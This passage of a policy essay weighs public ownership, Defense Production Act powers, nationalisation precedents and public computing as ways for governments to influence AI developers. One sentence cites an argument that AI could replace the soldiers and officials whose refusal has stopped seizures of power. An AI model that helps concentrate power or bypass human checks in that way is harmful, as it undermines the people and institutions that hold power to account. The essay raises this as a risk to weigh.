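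The gaps are small in absolute terms, at about one percentage point for air violations, while public utilities had 0.02 more health violations a year. The comparison controls for size, state, local income and other factors, but governments may own the harder cases, for example because a city had to take over a failing waterworks. When Konisky and Teodoro included every large source of air pollution instead of just power plants and hospitals, the difference was no longer statistically significant. In an earlier study of water systems, from 2008, Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec concluded that ownership made little difference to compliance, though Konisky and Teodoro argue that the study's detailed results mostly agree with theirs.

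Studies have linked private operation of public services to both lower and higher death rates. Sebastian Galiani, Paul Gertler and Ernesto Schargrodsky found in 2005 that child deaths fell by about 8% in the parts of Argentina that privatised their water supply. Benjamin Goodair and Aaron Reeves found in 2022 that in England, deaths from treatable causes rose where the health service paid private companies to do more of its work. Whether private operation is safer seems to depend a lot on the service and how closely officials watch the company.

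These studies compare public operation with private operation, but most of the 2026 proposals for AI would give the government shares in a company that still seeks profit. Po-Hsuan Hsu, Hao Liang and Pedro Matos studied that arrangement in *Leviathan Inc. and Corporate Environmental Engagement*. Among listed companies in dozens of countries, those with state owners scored better on environmental ratings. This is some evidence for public shareholding, but such ratings partly reward companies for having policies and publishing reports, which companies can do without causing less damage.

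### Nuclear reactors and the profit motive

The case for public ownership rests on the idea that profit makes companies careless. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested that idea on American nuclear reactors. Until the late 1990s, most reactors belonged to utilities, and state officials set the utilities' prices to cover their costs. Around 2000, about half the reactors passed to companies that sold electricity at market prices. Some policymakers feared the new owners would neglect safety.

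Private investors owned most of the reactors both before and after the sales, so this was not a test of state ownership. The difference after the sales was in how much the owner gained or lost depending on how well it ran the reactor.

Hausman compared the change in safety at reactors that were sold with the change over the same period at reactors that weren't. The detailed results below come from an earlier version of the study covering 103 reactors, in Hausman (2013), *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics*. The right-hand column adjusts for the sold reactors running more of the time, which gave them more chances to go wrong.

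| Type of event | Change after sale | Change for the same output |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned shutdowns and power changes | −17% | −28% |
| Fires | −46% | −54% |
| Serious enforcement actions by the regulator | −35% | −42% |

None of the changes in the middle column is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. In the right-hand column, the results for shutdowns and enforcement are significant, but the result for fires is not.

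The likely reason is that shutdowns became very expensive for the owner. Nuclear plants cost about 2.2 cents per kilowatt-hour to run, and the fossil-fuel plants they competed with cost about 4.1 cents, according to figures Hausman cites. If the market price equalled the fossil-fuel cost, a 1,000-megawatt reactor would lose about $450,000 each day it stood idle. A utility with regulated prices could often pass such losses on to its customers.

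A later paper, *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019), disputes the size of the improvement. After correcting problems in the data and methods of earlier research on unplanned shutdowns, it finds much smaller effects, which are no longer significant if 2008 and 2009 are excluded. The most cautious reading is that the profit motive did not make these reactors less safe and may have made them somewhat safer.

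Even that depends on a strong regulator that can shut an unsafe plant, as Hausman (2014) stresses in a summary for a London School of Economics blog, and AI has no such regulator. The data also don't measure the risk of a meltdown, only smaller events that are probably correlated with it. A company has too little reason to prevent a catastrophe, because the law limits what it would have to pay.

Profit can instead make firms less safe where poor quality is hard to see and seldom closes the business. Atul Gupta and colleagues found in 2021 that when private equity firms bought American nursing homes, deaths among short-stay patients rose by about a tenth. An AI developer's incentives resemble the reactor owner's if an unsafe model goes offline and stops earning, but are closer to the nursing home's if nobody notices the problem.

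### Volkswagen

The German state of Lower Saxony has owned part of Volkswagen since before the company was privatised in 1960. The Volkswagen Law of that year was designed to prevent a single private investor from controlling the company. It capped any shareholder's votes at 20% and gave both the federal government and Lower Saxony guaranteed seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. It also required a majority of more than 80% for major decisions, instead of the usual 75%, so that a holder of one fifth of the votes could block them.

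The EU's Court of Justice ruled against these terms in 2007. Germany repealed the cap and the guaranteed seats but kept the 80% rule, which the Court accepted in 2013. Lower Saxony holds about 12% of the capital but 20% of the votes, so it still has a veto. The company's articles of association also give the state two board seats.

From 2008 to 2015 Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that cheated on emissions tests. Some emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides on the road. The premier and economics minister of Lower Saxony, the German state that part-owns Volkswagen, were both on the supervisory board when the scandal broke, but neither had exposed the cheating. Researchers at West Virginia University measured the cars' emissions on the road, and Californian and federal regulators then pressed the company until it confessed.

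There is no good evidence that the state's representatives knew about the software. Volkswagen is one of Lower Saxony's largest employers, and the state has mostly used its influence to protect jobs and factories. Its two representatives on the 20-member board would have had little chance of finding a few lines of code that the company was hiding from regulators.

The state was close to the company in other ways. In 2017 it emerged that the premier, Stephan Weil, had sent Volkswagen a draft of a speech about the scandal before giving it, which he said was to check the facts. But ownership did not prevent a serious penalty, as prosecutors in Lower Saxony fined the company €1 billion in 2018. The fine went into the state's budget, and the state gained far more from it than it lost as a shareholder.

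The scandal shows that a large public stake, a veto and two board seats are not enough to uncover deliberate deception. One case cannot show that public ownership encourages cheating, however. Fiat Chrysler and Daimler also paid large settlements over diesel emissions in the United States, and no government held a blocking vote in either company.

### General Motors

The US Treasury owned far more of General Motors (GM) than Lower Saxony did of Volkswagen. It received 60.8% of GM in return for rescuing the company in 2008 and 2009, according to The Columbian. Meanwhile, millions of GM's older cars had an ignition switch that could slip out of position while the car was moving, turning off the engine and disabling the airbags.

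| Period | Treasury's stake | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2002–2005 | None | GM approved the switch although it failed the company's own specification, then rejected a better key that would have cost less than a dollar per car |
| July 2009 – November 2010 | 60.8% | The cars stayed on the road without a recall |
| Spring 2012 – December 2013 | About a third, falling to zero | GM staff knew that the switch could disable airbags but did not tell the regulator |
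| February 2014 | None | GM began the recall |

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney of the Southern District of New York Announces Criminal Charges*, GM admitted in 2015 that it had hidden the defect starting in the spring of 2012, and it forfeited $900 million. The Treasury had already lost its majority by then. The Arizona Attorney General (2018) alleged that the reorganised company had known of the defect since the company was formed in 2009, which would include the period of majority ownership.

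Roll Call's *Critics of GM Bailout Wonder Whether Government Ownership Hindered Response* (2014) reported that critics asked whether regulators had ignored the defect because taxpayers owned GM. GM had built all of the first 1.7 million recalled cars before its 2009 reorganisation, but the recall came only two months after the Treasury sold its last shares, which looks suspicious. However, NHTSA had already declined to open an investigation in 2007, before the rescue, and it made the same mistake in 2010, when the government owned a stake. Brookings, a think tank, suggested another explanation, that carmakers in general had too much influence over NHTSA.

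Private ownership did not prevent similar behaviour. Toyota, in which the US government held no shares, paid $1.2 billion in 2014 after admitting that it had misled the public about cars that accelerated unexpectedly.

The Treasury also did not try to make GM safer. It chose to leave daily management to the company and vote only on major matters. The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of TARP Assistance in the Restructuring of General Motors* explains that owning companies was not a goal of the rescue. The government wanted to sell its shares and recover as much money as it could. An owner with that aim has no particular reason to look for old defects, and a costly recall would have lowered the price of its shares. The government had lost about $10.5 billion by the time it sold its last shares.

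The deaths are hard to divide between periods. GM knew of 12 deaths, all from 2009 or earlier, when it began the recall, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Policy Issues in the General Motors Vehicle Recall* (2014). Its compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

### Small stakes, control and full public operation in AI

A passive stake, such as 5% of OpenAI without voting rights, would probably not make models safer, because it would not change managers' incentives. Even when the US Treasury owned 60.8% of GM, it learned nothing useful about the company's faulty ignition switches, because it had chosen not to ask.

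A controlling stake could do more, because the owner could tell directors to accept lower profits in exchange for better testing. But neither Lower Saxony nor the Treasury held its shares to improve safety, so their records are weak evidence of what an owner who did would achieve. Such an owner would need directors who understand AI and who get raw test results and incident reports straight from the engineers, rather than summaries approved by managers. Without that information, the directors would be in much the same position as Lower Saxony's two ministers.

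Full public operation would remove the shareholders who profit from skipping a test, which is its main attraction in Hart and colleagues' model. But regulators would find a public AI laboratory awkward to punish, because a fine would mostly move money from one part of the government to another. An outside regulator would therefore need the power to stop the laboratory's training runs and publish its violations. Congress would also have to resist exempting the laboratory from the rules, which would be tempting if it worked on national defence.

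The reactor results suggest that a regulator could make private developers more careful, without public ownership, if it could quickly take unsafe models offline. A developer would then lose revenue every day until it fixed the problem, much as a reactor's owner does. Anthropic lost most of June's sales from two models, which shows that such a penalty could be large. The penalty would work best against faults that show up early and often. A developer would have much less to fear from a rare disaster that no earlier incident had revealed. A public owner might have a stronger reason to guard against such a disaster, because it would have to deal with the damage.

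## Compulsory orders, takeover and state-run AI development

The Defense Production Act (DPA), which officials have cited as authority for buying shares, also lets the president order American companies to do certain work for national defence. Taking over a whole company would be much harder, legally and financially. Some writers on AI would go further and merge the leading American developers into one state project.

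### Orders that a company must accept

Three parts of the DPA remain in force. Title I covers compulsory orders, Title III covers financial incentives, and Title VII covers information, voluntary agreements and various other matters. Each could support different demands on an AI developer:

| Power | Example of a demand | Legal footing |
|---|---|---|
| Priority order (Title I) | Process the Pentagon's requests first when servers are busy | Strong |
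| Compelled contract (Title I) | Sell an existing model to an agency the company would rather not serve | Fairly strong, but weak if the agency wants a new model |
| Allocation (Title I) | Reserve a fifth of a data centre for military use | Broad wording, little tested |
| Financial incentives (Title III) | Build a data centre that foreign spies would struggle to break into | Strong, but the company must agree |
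| Information (Title VII) | Hand over the results of safety tests | Fairly strong, with a precedent from 2023 |
| Voluntary agreement (Title VII) | Share warnings about attacks with competitors | Strong, but the company must agree |

A priority order gets the customer the same product as other buyers, but sooner. These orders are routine, and the Pentagon places roughly 300,000 a year, for software as well as hardware.

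The other two powers in Title I are stronger. The president can require a company to accept a contract it is able to fulfil, and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions seem necessary for national defence. Officials used allocation to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic, but have rarely used it otherwise. Before using Title I to control a material's distribution in the civilian market, the president must find that the material is scarce and essential to defence, and that defence needs cannot be met otherwise without serious disruption.

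A company that wilfully disobeys faces a fine of at most $10,000, which is negligible for a frontier developer, but the people responsible can also go to prison for up to a year.

Title I is better suited to making a developer supply more than to making it more careful. An order reserving computing power for the military might slow a developer down by leaving less for training new models. But using a law about defence production to stop a company from producing something would stretch the law's purpose, and a court would probably want a clearer instruction from Congress.

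### An existing product or a new one

In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic, whose contract with the Pentagon ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes two demands the government might have made.

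One option was to supply the same Claude without the contract's restrictions. The government could argue that it wanted an existing product on different terms, since the model's weights would not change. Anthropic could reply that the restrictions were part of the service and that it did not sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone. Under the Act's regulations, a company may normally reject an order if the buyer refuses its usual terms of sale or if the company does not supply the item, but the Commerce Department can override both exceptions. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power slightly favours the government in this case.

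The other possible demand was to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain tasks, which looks much more like making a new product. Some federal agencies believe the Act can force companies to make things they do not ordinarily make, but James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, argues that Congress would have needed to say so clearly. The government's best reply is that the Act's definition of services includes developing a "critical technology item".

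Courts might be sceptical of that reply. The Supreme Court has become reluctant to find sweeping powers in ambiguous laws, and it recently used this reasoning to strike down most of President Trump's emergency tariffs. In 2016 a federal magistrate judge in New York refused to make Apple help the government unlock an iPhone, but that case is only a partial guide because the law involved was much vaguer than the DPA. Forced retraining would also raise an unsettled free-speech question, since a company might argue that training a model is expression.

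The distinction between old and new products is useful, but some demands fall in between. Developers often run a separate program that screens a model's requests and answers. Switching it off for one customer doesn't change the model's weights, but it gives that customer a product nobody else can buy. Winning the easier case, over an existing product, might also gain the government little. If the model has learned to refuse some requests, it will go on refusing them after the contract changes, and officials would then need an order to retrain it, which is the hardest kind to defend.

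Rozenshtein expects that a company facing a formal order would comply under protest and immediately ask a court to suspend it. Hegseth never tested the theory, and the legal question remains open. The Pentagon instead labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. A threat with a doubtful legal basis can still be useful to the government, because a company may give in rather than test it in court.

### Money and information

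Title III lets the government offer loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies to expand production needed for defence. In October 2026 the administration planned to spend up to $150 million in DPA funding on oil refineries, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). The Pentagon requested $30.4 billion in DPA funding for fiscal 2027, more than twice what Congress had provided since 2020, according to figures in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

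This money, unlike a licence, could get a developer to do work it would otherwise neglect. For example, the government could promise to buy tools for detecting deception in AI models if it judged them essential to defence. But $150 million would pay for only about one training run at the 10²⁶ threshold, so changing a frontier developer's priorities would take much more.

Title VII lets officials demand information and inspect a company's records and premises. President Biden used it in an October 2023 executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their training runs, their safety test results and how they protected their model weights. Republicans called this overreach, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

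A future president could issue a similar order without a new law. This would be an easy way for the government to learn more about frontier models. The order would not set a safety standard, however, and officials who learned of a dangerous model would still need another power to stop it.

### Agreements that would otherwise break antitrust law

If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed among themselves to delay their next models, they would risk a lawsuit, because competitors may not normally agree to restrict what they sell. The DPA offers a way round this, in four steps:

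1. The president, or an official acting for the president, finds that conditions may threaten national defence.
2. Officials and companies draft an agreement in meetings that a government employee chairs, with a full record.
3. The attorney general consults the head of the Federal Trade Commission and certifies that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the same purpose.
4. Companies that act within the agreement gain a defence against antitrust lawsuits. It lasts up to five years, and the government can renew it.

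Federal officials used such an agreement for medical supplies in 2020, and the Energy Department used the same power for nuclear fuel in 2025. For AI, the easiest case would be an agreement to share warnings about attacks on models or run joint security tests, since both would plainly help defence.

An agreement to slow development would be harder to justify, because the attorney general would have to accept that delay served national defence. That could be argued for a model that can break into military networks, but less easily for one whose main danger is to jobs. The agreement would bind only the companies that signed it, and any of them could leave. Still, it may be the best existing route to a joint pause, because Congress would not have to pass a new law and no company would have to pause alone.

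### The Act's expiry date

Most of the DPA expires unless Congress renews it. It lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. Congress then extended it to 30 September 2026.

Congress then extended the Act again, moving its expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026 (text on GovInfo, the government's publications site). Trump signed the law, which is mainly a stopgap budget, on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026).

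Four sections of the Defense Production Act (DPA) are permanent and would stay in force during a lapse, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*. They include the section on voluntary agreements, legal protection for companies that break other contracts to obey a DPA order, and the government's power to review foreign investments. During the 2025 lapse, agencies could not issue new priority contracts, but work under existing ones could continue, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. So a lapse would stop a president from compelling a developer to accept a new contract, but developers could still negotiate a joint safety agreement.

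A House committee voted 41 to 0 in April 2026 for a bill that would extend the Act to September 2031 and limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. Carrying out Hegseth's threat would then have required an emergency declaration first. This is a modest obstacle, since presidents often declare national emergencies, but it would make them state a reason in public. The Senate had no matching bill as of August.

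### Why a president cannot simply seize a company

In 1952, the Supreme Court struck down President Truman's seizure of steel mills, which he had carried out without using the DPA's power to requisition property. That power expired in 1953.

In April 1952, when American steelworkers were about to strike during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. The administration could still have used the requisition power, but it considered the procedures too slow and relied on the president's general authority instead. In June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. The mills went back to their owners, and the workers struck for 53 days.

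The usual test comes from Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when Congress has opposed it. The president's power to order the seizure of OpenAI today would probably be at or near its weakest, because Congress once granted a general power to requisition and then let it lapse.

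A few narrower powers remain. The Selective Service Act, for instance, lets the president take over a plant that refuses certain orders for the armed forces. The power covers articles that Congress has authorised exclusively for military or atomic use, a description that does not easily fit a chatbot that civilians also use.

The steel ruling limits what presidents can do without Congress. Congress could pass a law to take over a developer, and courts would probably uphold it if the takeover served a public purpose and the government paid the owners.

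### What a frontier developer would cost

The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" for private property that the government takes. Courts normally set this at market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. The Supreme Court held in a 1984 case about pesticide data that secret technical knowledge counts as property, so the government would have to pay even if it took only the model weights. When the army took over a laundry during the Second World War, the Court made the government pay for the laundry's lost customers as well as the use of its machines.

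Valuing a laundry is fairly simple because it has regular customers and steady profits. Most of a frontier developer's value lies in profits it might make years from now. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of dominating the industry, in which case it will be worth $7 trillion, and will otherwise be worth $150 billion. Its expected value is

0.1 × $7 trillion + 0.9 × $150 billion = $835 billion

which is close to OpenAI's valuation of $850 billion. If the chance of dominating is 15% instead, the figure rises to about $1.18 trillion. A disagreement of five percentage points, about something nobody can measure, changes the bill by more than $340 billion.

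A stock-market price would help value a listed company, but investors would react to talk of a takeover long before it happened. Courts try to ignore changes in value that the government's project caused. It would be difficult to separate those changes from wider market movements if officials had threatened the company for months.

The government might also pay for value it would not receive, because much of a developer's value depends on its researchers, who could resign the day after a takeover. The government would also have to decide what to do about the company's commitments to buy computing power, which can run to tens of billions of dollars.

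### From soft nationalisation to one project

Rules and contracts usually require no compensation, even when they reduce a company's value, so a government has a strong financial reason to increase its control without taking ownership. Writers on AI call this "soft nationalisation". The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes three stages that could come before a formal takeover. A single project would go further than taking over one company:

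| Stage | What the government can do | American example |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | See training plans and test results | The 2023 reporting order |
| Conditional permission | Delay or restrict a model | The June 2026 export controls on two Anthropic models |
| Operational integration | Direct classified work and claim computing capacity | Some early signs, such as the National Security Agency's reported use of Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese networks |
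| Takeover | Own or fully control a developer | None in AI |
| Single project | Run one organisation in place of competing developers | None in AI |

"Nationalisation" is a rather loose term. Boeing and other aircraft makers submit their designs to officials for approval, but they are not usually called nationalised. The label starts to fit at the integration stage, when the government helps decide what the company works on. A developer could reach that stage through a series of contracts or crises, without anyone in Congress voting for nationalisation.

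The Cairo Review expects developers to stay in private hands but become more like defence contractors, with security clearances and a duty to serve the government first in a crisis. It says Washington could go further in response to a model with plainly dangerous abilities, a major training run that officials discover too late, heavy military dependence on AI, or a Chinese breakthrough. It adds that a direct takeover would raise problems with compensation, competition law and the Constitution that would take time to resolve. This forecast seems reasonable, although a severe enough shock could make Congress act faster than usual.

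### Railways and atomic energy

American railways struggled to move troops, coal and food after the country entered the First World War in 1917. Competing companies sent freight cars east faster than ports could unload them. In late December President Wilson took control of the railways under a 1916 law that allowed this in wartime, whereas Truman later had no such authority from Congress.

The new Railroad Administration ran the lines as one system, pooling freight cars, cutting duplicate passenger trains and sharing terminals. Most of the existing managers stayed in their jobs. Congress promised the owners an annual payment equal to their average operating income over the three years to June 1917. The government raised wages and, later, fares and freight rates. The unions wanted public ownership to continue after the war, but Congress returned the railways on 1 March 1920. Federal control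 had cost taxpayers more than $1 billion.

This precedent shows that a government can merge competing companies quickly and later give them back. But the railways could already run trains, and the government's task was to coordinate them. The payment formula also would not work for a loss-making company like OpenAI, because a payment based on its past income would be negative.

Atomic energy is closer to AI as a technology but less close as an industry, because the government had built the first atomic bombs itself through the wartime Manhattan Project and there was no private industry to buy out. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put a civilian commission in charge of nearly all nuclear work. The commission owned the material for bombs and the plants that made it, and the law kept designs secret, even from Britain, which had helped develop the bomb. Companies and universities ran many of the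 sites under contract.

The government still has a monopoly on nuclear weapons, but its civilian monopoly ended in stages. Congress allowed private reactors under licence in 1954 and private ownership of nuclear fuel in 1964. In 1974 it abolished the commission, partly because the same body had been both promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety.

The United States lost its monopoly on the atomic bomb in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one. The Manhattan Project was secret, but Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on it, had passed designs to the Soviets. Britain tested its own bomb in 1952. An AI monopoly would be harder to maintain, because foreign developers already have capable models and need no rare material comparable to enriched uranium, although they do need advanced chips.

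### Would a single project be safer?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a government-led project in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that the US government would be running one by 2027 or 2028, probably with the companies as partners or contractors. He argued that start-ups cannot protect such powerful technology from foreign spies, and that a country with a secure lead can use part of that lead to work on safety.

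The point about racing is partly persuasive. If two American developers are two weeks apart, the leader loses its lead by pausing for a month. If they merge, a month's pause uses up only part of their lead of several months over China. But the government could get much of this benefit without a merger by making all American developers pause together. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would fit within that lead.

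A state project could vet its staff more strictly and keep its models in protected buildings. But it would also put the most valuable secrets in one place, and the Manhattan Project shows that one well-placed spy can be enough to leak them. The government could instead require stricter security from private developers and help pay for it.

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research nonprofit, found that centralising Western AGI development would have unclear effects on racing and security. They leaned tentatively against it because it would concentrate power. When several developers compete, customers can switch, and a worried engineer can leave for another company. With one project, whoever controlled it could control the most capable AI in the country. Davidson, Hadshar and Lukas Finnveden argued in *AI-Enabled Coups*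 (2025) that AI could replace the soldiers and officials whose refusal to cooperate has often stopped a seizure of power.

People with different politics share this concern. David Sacks, the Trump adviser who criticised Amodei's plan, argued in August 2025 that close competition among AI developers was healthy, partly because it avoided centralised control. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has warned that sweeping state control over advanced computing would itself be dangerous. Courts and Congress could supervise a state project, but they supervise secret work least well, and much of the project would be secret. This seems the strongest argument against a single project.

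Keeping talent is a more practical problem. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, a pseudonymous former technical worker at a frontier developer, imagines the government forcing Anthropic to retrain its model. In this scenario, staff work fewer late nights and a few senior safety researchers resign. Investors then see political risk and pay less for shares, which makes it harder for the company to buy computing power. The government rescues the company and adds more conditions, customers leave for better models, and the government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

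The scenario is invented, and each step could go differently. For example, Sacks said in November 2025 that there would be no federal bailout for AI. But the worry about staff is plausible. Meta hired top researchers with enormous pay packages and still failed to catch the leaders, as jhallard notes, so money alone does not build a good team. The Manhattan Project did attract brilliant scientists, but during a war that most of them wanted to help win. The problem would shrink if AI models came to do most of the research, because the work would depend less on staff who could resign.

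Foreign competitors could gain in two ways. The Cairo Review warns that customers who fear sudden American restrictions may turn to Chinese models with published weights. Beijing might also treat an American state project as a military programme and speed up its own. China's government could take over its developers more easily than Washington could, but it has so far preferred to steer them, partly because a takeover might drive away the engineers and entrepreneurs it needs.

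A law that created a single AI project could at least set an end date. In 1918 Congress required the Railroad Administration to return the railways within 21 months of the peace, and it did. An AI project would need a similar deadline and probably an outside body to enforce it, because officials would be giving up something far more useful to them than the railways were.

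## Publicly provided computing, models and safety testing

A government can gain influence over AI by supplying computing, models or safety tests itself, without taking over a developer or merging several into a state project. Several governments already do this, though on a far smaller scale than the private companies.

### What a public supplier can change

A "public option" is a publicly run service that people can choose instead of a private one, such as a state university. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) makes the legal case for public options in AI. It divides the industry into layers, from chips and cloud computing up to models and applications, and finds that a few companies dominate several of them. The shorter version, *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Sitaraman and Narechania, 2023), argues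 that such concentration can discourage investment, harm users and threaten national security. Narechania and Sitaraman's remedies include rules that make dominant companies treat customers equally and public computing that gives those customers an alternative.

A public supplier also learns what the service costs. In the 1930s President Franklin Roosevelt wanted to use the Tennessee Valley Authority's electricity prices as a "yardstick" for judging private ones. Private utilities objected that the comparison was unfair because the authority had cheap federal money and tax advantages. A public AI laboratory would need to publish its full costs, including subsidies, to avoid the same complaint.

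If a public laboratory publishes its training data or reports its test failures, private developers will find it harder to claim that this is impossible. The laboratory's staff also learn things about AI that officials could not learn from company reports. In a 2024 paper for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, Sitaraman and Alex Pascal, a former White House official, argue on security grounds that a government that can build some AI itself depends less on contractors and is harder for them to mislead.

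The effect on prices is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a company sells 100 hospitals an AI service that summarises patients' records. Each hospital buys a thousand summaries a day, which cost the company $2 to produce, and pays $10. A public body then offers a plainer service at its own cost of $4. If hospitals think the private service is worth $3 more, the most they will pay for it is

public price + value of the private service's advantage = $4 + $3 = $7

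If its advantage were worth $8, the limit would be $12 and the company could ignore the public service.

The public supplier also needs enough capacity to make the company cut its price. If the company cut its price to $7, it would keep all 100 hospitals and earn $5 from each, or $500 a day. If it kept charging $10 and lost a share *s* of the hospitals, it would earn $800 × (1 − *s*). The company would therefore earn more by cutting its price only if it would otherwise lose more than 37.5% of the hospitals. A public service with room for ten hospitals would help those ten and leave the other 90 paying $10.

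### California's insulin

California has tried this with medicines. In 2022 its legislature approved $100 million for cheaper insulin, and the state signed a $50 million contract with Civica, a nonprofit drugmaker. Civica had hoped to sell insulin for about $30 a vial by 2024, but its own versions were delayed, and it had not started clinical trials by January 2025, according to the Times of San Diego. Civica turned to another manufacturer, Biocon Biologics, which now supplies insulin pens under the state's CalRx brand.

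The pens went on sale on 1 January 2026. Pharmacies pay $45 for a pack of five and patients should pay no more than $55, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom announces affordable CalRx® insulin* (2025). The price covers production and distribution but includes no profit, according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *California Becomes First U.S. State to Market and Sell Its Own Insulin*. The state says most popular brands are priced at $89 to $411.

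Uptake has been slow. The state distributed just over 120,000 packs in the first seven months, according to KFF Health News' *Newsom Promotes Affordable Insulin*. If each patient uses about one pack a month, that would supply some 17,000 people. Nearly 3.7 million adults in the state have a diabetes diagnosis, though many do not need insulin. The state does not know how many packs patients received. Some pharmacists had never heard of the product, and Geoffrey Joyce, a health economist at the University of Southern California, called the effort "largely symbolic" so far.

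Patients can use CalRx insulin in place of Lantus, the leading brand, with no loss of quality. If this market worked as in the hospital example, that would force the price of Lantus down towards $45. Yet pharmacies were paying $92.39 for a pack of Lantus when California announced its price, according to American Community Media's *California to Offer $11 Insulin*. The market for medicines is more complicated because insurers and their agents negotiate private rebates on brand-name drugs, and an insured patient who pays a fixed charge saves little by switching.

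The drugmakers did cut their prices, but well before California had anything to sell. On 1 March 2023 Eli Lilly announced that it would reduce the list prices of its most common insulins by 70%, as ACP's *Insulin prices drop, may spur long-term trend* (2023) reported. Its two main competitors followed within weeks. Experts offered two explanations in KFF Health News' *Eli Lilly Slashed Insulin Prices. This Starts a Race to the Bottom*:

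- Lilly may have feared losing customers to Civica, California and other newcomers. It set the price of its unbranded insulin at $25 a vial, $5 below Civica's planned price. An analyst quoted by CBS News also credited public pressure and new competitors for the companies' decision to limit what patients pay.
- Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, charges drugmakers rebates that grow when they raise prices faster than inflation. A cap on these rebates was about to end, so a company could have owed more than the price of the drug. The law firm Mintz (2024) reported that the three companies would avoid hundreds of millions of dollars in rebates by cutting prices.

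The Medicaid change probably mattered more to the timing, because all three companies acted within weeks of one another and most of the cuts took effect around when the cap ended. Competition may have helped, but the rule change seems to have done more than the public supplier, which was still years from its first sale.

California has had more success with naloxone, a nasal spray that reverses opioid overdoses. The state buys large quantities to give away, so it did not have to persuade insurers or patients to switch. CalRx naloxone has cost $19 since January 2026, less than half the original market price. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *CalRx drives down the cost of naloxone* (2025) puts the direct savings since May 2024 at $39.6 million. It attributes another $56 million in savings to lower prices from other sellers, but this is the state's own estimate, and some of those prices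 might have fallen anyway. California's experience suggests that a public AI supplier should start with customers the government already controls, such as its own agencies.

### Public computing

*The Global Rise of Public AI* (Economic Security Project, 2025) describes several ways that governments are providing AI. Many governments start with computing, because academics cannot afford the machines that companies use.

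In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF) has run a pilot of the National AI Research Resource since January 2024. It gives researchers free time on public supercomputers and computers lent by companies. In 2023, an official task force had recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years on the full version. NSF has since announced much smaller sums, such as $100 million for state and regional computing hubs in August 2026. The next month it created a permanent operations centre, which the University of California San Diego and the University of Texas at Austin will run (Jamison, 2026, *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource*). The White House has also pledged $5 billion for AI in government-backed research, although it expects total federal research funding to fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific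 research*).

SB 53, California's AI transparency law, set up a group to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and others. The law provided no money and made the group's work depend on a later budget.

Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol has been fully open since July 2025, and the British government plans to expand its public research computing twentyfold by 2030. Germany's JUPITER is among the ten most powerful supercomputers in the world, according to *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026), published by EuroHPC JU, the joint body through which the European Union and participating countries buy supercomputers.

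| Programme | Public money | Size | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National AI Research Resource | No large dedicated budget | Shared time on existing machines | Pilot, with a new operations centre |
| CalCompute | None in its founding law | Undecided | Design report due by 1 January 2027 |
| Isambard-AI | £225 million | 5,448 Nvidia chips, about 5 megawatts | Running |
| JUPITER | About €500 million | About 24,000 Nvidia chips, about 16 megawatts | Running |
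| European gigafactories | €1 billion from the EU so far, and at least as much from member states | At least 600,000 chips if all seven go ahead | Bidding stage |

The gigafactories are the most ambitious of these plans. In July 2026 EuroHPC invited companies to build up to seven of them. Four would have at least 75,000 AI chips each and three at least 100,000, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). According to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), EuroHPC will choose the winners in early 2027 and expects the gigafactories to open within 18 months, which means around the second half of 2028.

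Private companies will own and run the sites, so the plan is closer to procurement than to public provision. Governments promise to buy computing time once a site is running, instead of paying for construction. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the EU will commit at most 17% of the cost of the computing equipment and that member states must at least match it. For equipment costing €4 billion, the EU could promise up to €680 million, and member states would promise at least as much. The owners would have to find other customers for the rest of their capacity.

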